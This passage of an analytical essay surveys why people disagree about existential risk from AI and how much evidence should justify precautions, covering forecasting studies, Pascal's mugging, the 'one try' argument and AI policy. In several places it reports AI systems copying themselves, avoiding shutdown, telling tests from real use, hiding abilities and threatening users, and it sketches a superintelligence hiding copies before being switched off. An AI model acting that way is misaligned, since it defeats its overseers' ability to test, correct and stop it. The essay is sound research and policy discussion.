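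One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Such a finding would worry the sceptics, who wanted demonstrations more than theory, and its absence would reassure the worried participants. The institute expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7. Most of each side's other top questions mattered little to the other side. The worried participants cared most about progress in alignment research, and the sceptics about lethal technologies and AI that visibly sought power. Evidence about near-term economic effects, which people often argue about, would have changed few minds.

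The remaining disagreement came from different starting assumptions. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group started from the fact that many large mammals died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. They were also more willing to trust a theoretical argument with several steps.

The Forecasting Research Institute found that each group could summarise the other's arguments well, which is evidence that they didn't simply misunderstand each other. But one reader of the results noticed that the sceptics' summary left out the first point in the worried group's account of its own view, which was that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right. Lifland made the same complaint. The two groups may have been multiplying probabilities along different chains of steps.

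Other readers disagreed about what to conclude from the failure to persuade. One suggested that people who predict a break with the past always need a longer argument than people who don't, so making a long argument doesn't show a special taste for theory. Another replied that this doesn't make long arguments reliable. He thought that failing to persuade intelligent people with a good forecasting record is a very strong sign that an argument isn't good enough.

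The sceptics' resistance is probably only weak evidence against the argument. They said they gave little weight to theoretical arguments of this kind. If they would have kept their views whether the argument was good or bad, the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Their resistance would be more informative if sound theoretical arguments had changed their minds on other subjects.

### LeCun, Yampolskiy and the podcast

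Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, tried to find the points of dispute without recruiting participants. They took 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, where many well-known people have discussed AI, and used language models to rewrite what the guests said as premises and conclusions. Two models did each task separately and a third combined their answers. Each premise was classified as a present fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value judgement. The models also added premises that a speaker seemed to rely on but never stated.

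They then compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments, two at a time, and marked where they contradicted each other. If settling one contradiction would also remove another, they counted only the first as a *root*. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, had argued that the dangers are manageable because AI will improve gradually and people have always found countermeasures to new technology. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, had argued that permanent control of a superintelligence is as impossible as a perpetual motion machine, and that humanity gets no second chance. Neither disputes that extinction would be terrible. They found three roots: whether abilities will grow slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, whether other, well-behaved AIs could make a failure recoverable, and whether the history of countermeasures applies to failures that nobody survives.

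The same pattern held across the 7,526 pairs of arguments about existential risk that contradicted each other. Claims about cause and effect made up 40% of the roots of disagreement, and forecasts made up 26%. Present facts made up 19%, about half of what we would expect from how often speakers mentioned them. Values made up 11%. In arguments about AI companions, speakers disagreed more often about what counts as a real human connection and how much it is worth.

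These figures describe what guests said on one podcast, which may not be what convinced them. The models had to fill in at least one premise behind three quarters of the conclusions, although two people checked the results for thirty speakers. The thousands of pairs come from just 193 arguments, 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic, so they provide much less evidence than that many independent pairs would. Koçak and colleagues allow for this in their statistics. They don't try to judge whether the premises are true.

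They hope that disagreements over forecasts will shrink as evidence comes in. The adversarial collaboration suggests this will happen slowly, because the forecasts that divided people most were about events long after 2030. Differences in values can also matter, and they probably explain much of the disagreement over Carlsmith's premise 6.

### Evidence for one step at a time

Dividing an argument into steps is a good way to find where people disagree. In three such exercises, with different people and methods, the disagreement was over roughly the same question of what happens between the arrival of very capable AI and the loss of human control. This helps anyone deciding what to study next.

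Breaking an argument into steps adds no evidence for any of them. Carlsmith's 40% for premise 5 is a judgement, just as a direct guess at the total would be, and six judgements can be further off than one. If each of his probabilities were 25% too high, their product would be almost four times what it should be. The evidence for each step still has to be examined separately, as *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) does for claims close to Carlsmith's premises.

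That evidence will usually bear on one step more than on the rest. For example, OpenAI and Apollo's success in reducing covert action bears mainly on premise 3. If Carlsmith halved his 40% for that premise in response and left the later premises unchanged, his total would fall from about 5% to about 2.6%. But he might also have to raise his figure for premise 4, because if most systems were easy to make safe, the ones that still went wrong might be unusually well hidden.

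## How much evidence is needed before acting

Acting on a claim can require much less evidence than believing it, because the decision to act also depends on how bad each mistake would be. People insure their houses without believing that they will burn down. Similarly, someone who thinks Carlsmith's 5% estimate is far too high can still favour precautions against AI.

### A precaution that costs 1

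Suppose a precaution costs 1 and would avert a loss of 100. If *p* is the probability of the loss, the precaution is worth taking when

p × 100 > 1

which means at any probability above 1%. At 2% it is a good purchase, though the buyer should be 98% confident that she will never need it. A company that holds back a new model because it exceeded its instructions in tests may likewise think that the model is probably harmless.

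The 1% threshold applies only if the precaution always works. If it works one time in four, the threshold rises to 4%. The precaution may also do harm. For example, if a country restricts its own AI companies, this could add one percentage point to the chance that a more careless company abroad causes a different loss of 100. That would double the expected loss from taking the precaution, from 1 to 2, and raise the threshold to 8% if the precaution still works only one time in four.

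An unreliable probability matters only if the true figure could be on the other side of the threshold at which a precaution becomes worth its cost. Estimates of the probability of extinction by AI run from below one in a million to above 90%, so the threshold for an expensive precaution will usually fall within that range, and nobody can show that the precaution is worth its cost. A very cheap precaution may be worth taking on all but the lowest estimates. Unreliable probabilities are therefore a much better argument against expensive precautions than against cheap ones.

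The sum also doesn't show who gains and who loses. A householder who buys insurance pays the premiums and receives any payout herself. But a law that restricts AI may benefit almost everyone a little while a few companies and their users bear most of the burden. The total can be positive even though those people are worse off, and they will want to know why they should accept the law.

### Pascal's mugging

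If the possible loss or gain is large enough, acting has the higher expected value at any probability above zero. Yudkowsky named this problem *Pascal's mugging* in 2007, and Bostrom (2009) turned it into a dialogue. A mugger asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him with 1,000 quadrillion days of happy life. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger can do this at one in ten quadrillion, so his expected gain is 100 happy days. He values the wallet at one happy day, so by his own rule of maximizing expected value he has to hand it over. The case differs from Pascal's wager about God because all its quantities are finite (EA Forum, *Pascal's mugging*).

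Philosophers have not agreed on a solution, but Pascal's calculation has two weaknesses. Nobody can tell a probability of one in ten quadrillion from one a thousand times smaller, and mistaking one for the other would reverse the decision. He also has no more reason to expect a vast reward for giving up the wallet than for keeping it, since some other stranger might reward people who refuse muggers. A tiny probability should not determine a decision when its only basis is that we can't rule something out, and when equally tiny probabilities favour doing the opposite.

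Most people who worry about AI deny that their argument is like Pascal's, because their probabilities aren't tiny. A 5% chance that all eight billion people die amounts to 400 million expected deaths, and even a 1% chance amounts to 80 million. Those figures are alarming without counting future generations. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that a 1% risk of losing billions of lives would have drastic implications for policy, but they dispute the 1%. They also note that some advocates do count everyone who might ever live. An argument that a one-in-a-trillion risk deserves top priority because trillions of trillions of future lives are at stake is much closer to Pascal's.

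One person's chance of making a difference can be tiny even if the danger is large. An EA Forum post compares this to voting. If one vote has a one-in-ten-million chance of deciding an election, and the result matters £100 to each of 50 million people, the vote's expected value to them is £500 in total. Hardly anyone calls that a Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny chance of a huge payoff is used to justify a demand. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, however, a stranger in a pub asks for a pint of beer because everyday actions have an infinitesimal chance of affecting humanity's long-term future. The voter knows how votes decide elections and which candidate hers helps, but nobody knows whether buying the pint would help the future or harm it. Work on AI safety can resemble either case, depending on how well anyone can predict what it will achieve.

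### Only one try

For a risk of several per cent, the ordinary sum applies, and much then depends on whether people could recover from a mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares think they could not. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, part of the online supplement to their book, they separate the time before any AI could kill everyone from the time after. Their argument has four steps and a conclusion:

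1. Developers can safely test only AIs that are too weak to kill everyone.
2. The methods that make those AIs safe must also work on an AI that could kill everyone.
3. Whether they will depends on how an AI's mind changes as it becomes much more capable, and nobody can fully test a theory of that in advance.
4. If the theory is wrong, everyone dies and nobody can correct it.
5. So developers should not build such an AI with anything like their present understanding.

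In one analogy, testing whether a weak AI would be safe with more power is like testing whether a coworker, Bob, would be safe as dictator of a country. You could first make him mock dictator of a town, but the townspeople would be watching him and could still throw him out, so his good behaviour there would reveal little about what he would do with an army. Tricking a weak AI into thinking it could take over wouldn't be a good test either, because an AI that people can fool with a fake weapon differs from one that can build a real one.

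Yudkowsky had already called this the "first critical try" in *AGI Ruin* (2022), and some readers took him to mean that people can learn nothing from weaker AIs. In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky (2026) says he meant that people can learn from weaker AIs but may not learn enough. His main example is Mars Observer, an $813 million probe that NASA lost in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. NASA had flown earlier probes and knew the relevant physics almost perfectly. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapour leaked past a valve during eleven months in zero gravity and exploded when the engine restarted. No test on Earth had reproduced those conditions.

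He also argues that developers can't count on patching a superintelligence later, because a mistake could disable their means of correcting it. NASA could send new software to its Viking 1 lander on Mars, but a 1982 update meant to protect the battery accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and the lander could never receive another update.

Critics reply that ability will rise through stages, and that people can find and fix errors at each one. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who expects "to learn a lot about alignment from experiments and trial and error". Another commenter grants that there will be critical tries, since every level of capability carries some chance of a catastrophe nobody can undo, but he thinks work with weaker AIs can substantially change that chance. Researchers could study the weaker AIs' faults, use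 them to strengthen computer security, and have them research how to make later AIs safe. The critical essay *All technical alignment plans are steps in the dark* describes a similar plan, in which researchers experiment on the strongest AIs they have and gradually hand the research over to them.

The total risk from AI can depend heavily on what people learn as it develops. As an invented example, suppose AI passes through ten stages, each with a 5% chance of an irreversible catastrophe. If people learn nothing, the total risk is about 40%. If the lessons of each stage halve the risk at the next, the total is under 10%. But suppose those lessons don't help at the last stage, where an AI can first defeat humanity, and the risk there is 50%. The total is then about 55%, even though the risk halved at each earlier stage.

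So the two sides mainly disagree about how much of what people learn will carry over. The table lists some facts that would help settle this.

| Question | Answer that supports Yudkowsky and Soares | Answer that supports their critics |
|---|---|---|
| Do corrections last? | Each more capable generation brings serious faults that earlier corrections don't prevent | Corrections to one generation mostly hold in the next |
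| Can researchers predict how a model will behave when it first gets new powers? | Their predictions often fail | Their predictions usually succeed |
| Do bad goals show early? | Models misbehave only where they could succeed | Weak models misbehave clumsily, where people can catch them |
| How much time is there between generations? | Weeks | Years |

None of these would test the last stage itself. Yudkowsky and Soares are right that some step will be the first of its kind, but many such steps are not very dangerous. Mars Observer failed, but other probes reached Mars, and both Viking landers worked on its surface. The "one try" argument shows that a mistake might be permanent. The likelihood of a mistake depends on how well people understand what they are building. Yudkowsky and Soares have a good case here, since engineers understand a probe's valves far better than anyone understands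 the inside of a language model.

Yudkowsky and Soares would set an extremely high standard of evidence for building a superintelligence. They imagine aliens who offer humanity great wealth for making an interstellar delivery and threaten to destroy it if it fails. In this scenario, scientists have just discovered Newton's laws, which predict almost everything they can measure. A regulator would still have to refuse the offer because of a small unexplained anomaly in Mercury's orbit, the kind of clue that later pointed to Einstein's theory. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that a real regulator probably wouldn't know to refuse, which is one reason they think nobody should try to build a superintelligence.

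### Who has to be persuaded

Narayanan and Kapoor place a high burden of proof on people who want to restrict AI, for reasons of legitimacy as well as accuracy. They write that in a liberal democracy, the state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A private company may act on a forecaster's hunch, but a government has to justify a policy to the people it burdens, and it can't do that if the forecaster has no explanation to give. Narayanan and Kapoor think this matters most when a policy's burdens are large and fall unevenly. Their example is a ban on releasing AI models openly for anyone to download and modify, which would require companies and users to give up something valuable now because of a speculative risk later.

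In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill about catastrophic risks from the largest AI models, explaining that the state's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Several members of Congress had urged him to reject the bill, arguing that there was little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties.

The principle can also count against AI companies. Someone who lives near a proposed reactor can reasonably reject the belief that it is safe, and governments require the operator to show that it won't explode. If an AI could kill people who never agreed to its release, they too can ask for a justification they could accept. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that people have seen reactors melt down, but nobody has seen a superintelligence. That is a fair reason to demand more evidence before restricting AI, but it doesn't show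 that those who want restrictions should bear the whole burden of proof.

For now, Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible. Better computer security is an obvious candidate, since it protects against human criminals as well as any future AI. One of their readers asked whether a policy should also have to help if the risk is high. This is a good question, because some policies would pass their test and still do almost nothing about a serious danger. Better passwords, for example, would be worth having but inadequate if the risk of catastrophe were 20%.

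### Tobacco, fossil fuels and the demand for proof

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that a high standard of evidence can prevent people from ever getting the evidence. They ask readers to guess the sources of three hard-to-distinguish statements that current knowledge doesn't justify action: a doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress about tobacco, a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and the 2024 letter against SB 1047. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who had helped the company delay regulation, later called the demand for scientific proof "a formula for inaction and delay".

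The similar wording shows only that people can misuse a demand for evidence. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, so the tobacco industry was disputing evidence that existed, whereas most of the evidence about superintelligence is missing. The ozone layer, another of Casper and colleagues' examples, is a better match because scientists predicted the damage before anyone detected it, and the prediction led people to look for it. But those scientists could look for the damage in the atmosphere itself, while someone who predicts what a superintelligence would do has to look for signs of it in much weaker systems.

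Casper and colleagues' stronger point is that the available evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose, and Microsoft never published a full account of why its Bing chatbot had threatened users. Harms that are easy to measure get more study than subtle ones. A disaster without precedent isn't in the record until it happens, and the space shuttle *Challenger* flew successfully nine times before it broke up on its tenth launch. Companies that regulation would affect also produce much of the research. Casper and colleagues report that five of the seventeen academics who signed a prominent call for evidence-based AI policy had business ties that the article didn't disclose.

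Casper and colleagues conclude that governments should begin with rules that produce evidence. *Substantive* regulation limits what developers may do with AI, and *process* regulation limits how they go about it. In food law, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. They accept that ignorance can be a good reason to delay a ban, but think it is a reason to require labels sooner, because labels reduce the ignorance. They propose 15 goals for process regulation of AI.

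| Purpose | Goals |
|---|---|
| Study the risks | A government institute for AI |
| Make developers keep records | Registration of advanced models; basic information and intended uses; internal risk assessments; independent risk assessments; plans to reduce risks; reports on effects after release; security measures; use of computing power; shutdown procedures |
| Let others use the records | Access for the authorities, with an edited version for the public; power for courts to compare a developer's records with those of its competitors |
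| Help outsiders learn of problems | Labels on AI-generated content; protection for whistleblowers; reports of serious incidents |

By their count, in February 2025 Canada and the United Kingdom had met only the first of these goals, the European Union had gone furthest, and nobody had given courts the power to compare records. They think records matter because companies have a reason not to write dangers down unless the law requires it. Lawyers warn engineers that an email about a design flaw may later help someone sue the company.

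Developers may object that all this is burdensome, or that the information will lead to stricter laws. Casper and colleagues reply that large developers have already promised to do the most demanding parts. They add that if a legislature later passes stricter laws because of the records, that is what advocates of evidence-based policy say should happen. This is a convincing answer to the worry about stricter laws, but they are too quick to call the burden of extra paperwork negligible, because it can be much heavier for a small company than for a large one. Still, the burden is far lighter than that of a ban, and many of the 15 goals would pass Narayanan and Kapoor's test. Reports of serious incidents, for example, would be useful even if no AI ever threatened humanity.

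### The evidence dilemma

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call the choice between acting early and waiting the *evidence dilemma*. AI changes quickly, but collecting and assessing evidence about its effects takes time. Policymakers who act too soon may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, and those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave people in danger. The dilemma is sharpest for risks from future abilities, where the evidence comes from laboratory studies, modelling and theory. Bengio and colleagues add that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability may go unnoticed until after release.

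Whether to wait before taking the precaution that costs 1 depends on how likely the danger is to be real and how soon it could strike. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the danger is real, and a year of research costing 0.1 would settle the question. If the danger cannot strike during that year, the expected cost of waiting is 0.12 (0.1 for the research plus 0.02 for the chance of then needing the precaution), much less than the cost of acting now. But a real danger might strike before the year is over. Waiting still has the lower expected cost unless the chance of such an early strike, if the danger is real, is above 44%. If the danger has a 20% chance of being real, that threshold falls to about 3.5%.

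This helps explain why people who read the same evidence disagree about whether to wait. The calculation also assumes that the research will give a clear answer. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that no test on weaker AIs can settle the question, a year of waiting is much less useful.

In 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, several AI companies added safeguards to new models before release because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The companies acted without proof that the models would help, and it remains unclear how far the difficulty of getting materials and equipment would stop a novice anyway. The decision was reasonable because the safeguards were a small burden compared with the harm of an epidemic. It was also fairly easy, since the companies could still sell the models, so it is weaker evidence of what they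 would do if the only adequate precaution were not to release a model at all.

An *if-then commitment* is a way to make part of the decision in advance. A company might promise that if a model can do a specific dangerous thing, the company will restrict access until certain safeguards are in place. Sceptics lose little by agreeing, because they expect the condition will never be met, and worried people get a promise without having to win the argument now. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated documents describing how they would manage such risks. Most of these promises are voluntary, though, and Bengio and colleagues report that there is no established way to check, before a model's release, the developer's decision that the risk is acceptable. A commitment also fails if the model hides the ability that should trigger it.

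### Popular reasons to dismiss the risk

Some critics think the danger doesn't deserve much attention, so governments need not choose between acting and waiting. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstruct three such arguments from newspapers, interviews and blogs, and find none of them convincing.

The *distraction argument* is that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI already does, such as biased decisions and false information. It supposedly does so by increasing hype and investment, letting technology executives dominate the debate, and turning companies and politicians towards the distant future. Swoboda and colleagues answer that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment, and that Newsom signed several bills about deepfakes in the same month that he vetoed SB 1047. These examples don't rule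 out distraction, and Swoboda and colleagues concede that there may be some. But even if the argument succeeded, it would show that discussing the risk does harm, not that the risk is small. Anyone who accepts it should count distraction among the harms of taking precautions, and so require more evidence before acting, but some amount of evidence would still be enough.

According to the *argument from human frailty*, AI can threaten humanity only if people are careless, foolish or malicious. Since we already have good reasons to guard against those failings, nobody needs to devote many resources to scenarios about superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues reply that the argument is trivial if every mistake counts as frailty, because then every technological disaster is due to frailty. If only some mistakes count, many researchers might together cause a disaster even though each acted sensibly.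 Either way, people have to study the possible disasters to find out which mistakes would cause them. This reply seems right, though the argument does give a good reason for measures that would also prevent ordinary accidents.

The *checkpoints argument* is the most substantial of the three. Before an AI could destroy humanity, people would have to build it, give it resources, automate the economy it depends on, let it access dangerous weapons and fail to switch it off. They could stop at any of these points. The psychologist Steven Pinker, for example, advises people not to build a malevolent and all-powerful computer.

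Swoboda and colleagues think the checkpoints after a superintelligence exists are nearly worthless, because it could earn money on financial markets, break into military networks and hide copies of itself before anyone tried to switch it off. This is plausible for an AI vastly more capable than people that already has internet access. But they derive most of these abilities from Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, without asking what access the AI would start with.

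The remaining checkpoint is the decision to build a superintelligence. To use it, people would have to recognise that the next model was dangerous, and competing companies and countries would have to agree to stop. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that either would happen. New abilities have surprised developers before, and when an open letter in 2023 asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, no leading company paused. (Swoboda's co-author Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the letter.) The companies' refusal is only weak evidence of what they would do after a serious accident. But if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, an accident with a superintelligence would come too late to persuade anyone, so the companies would have to stop after accidents with weaker systems, or before any accident.
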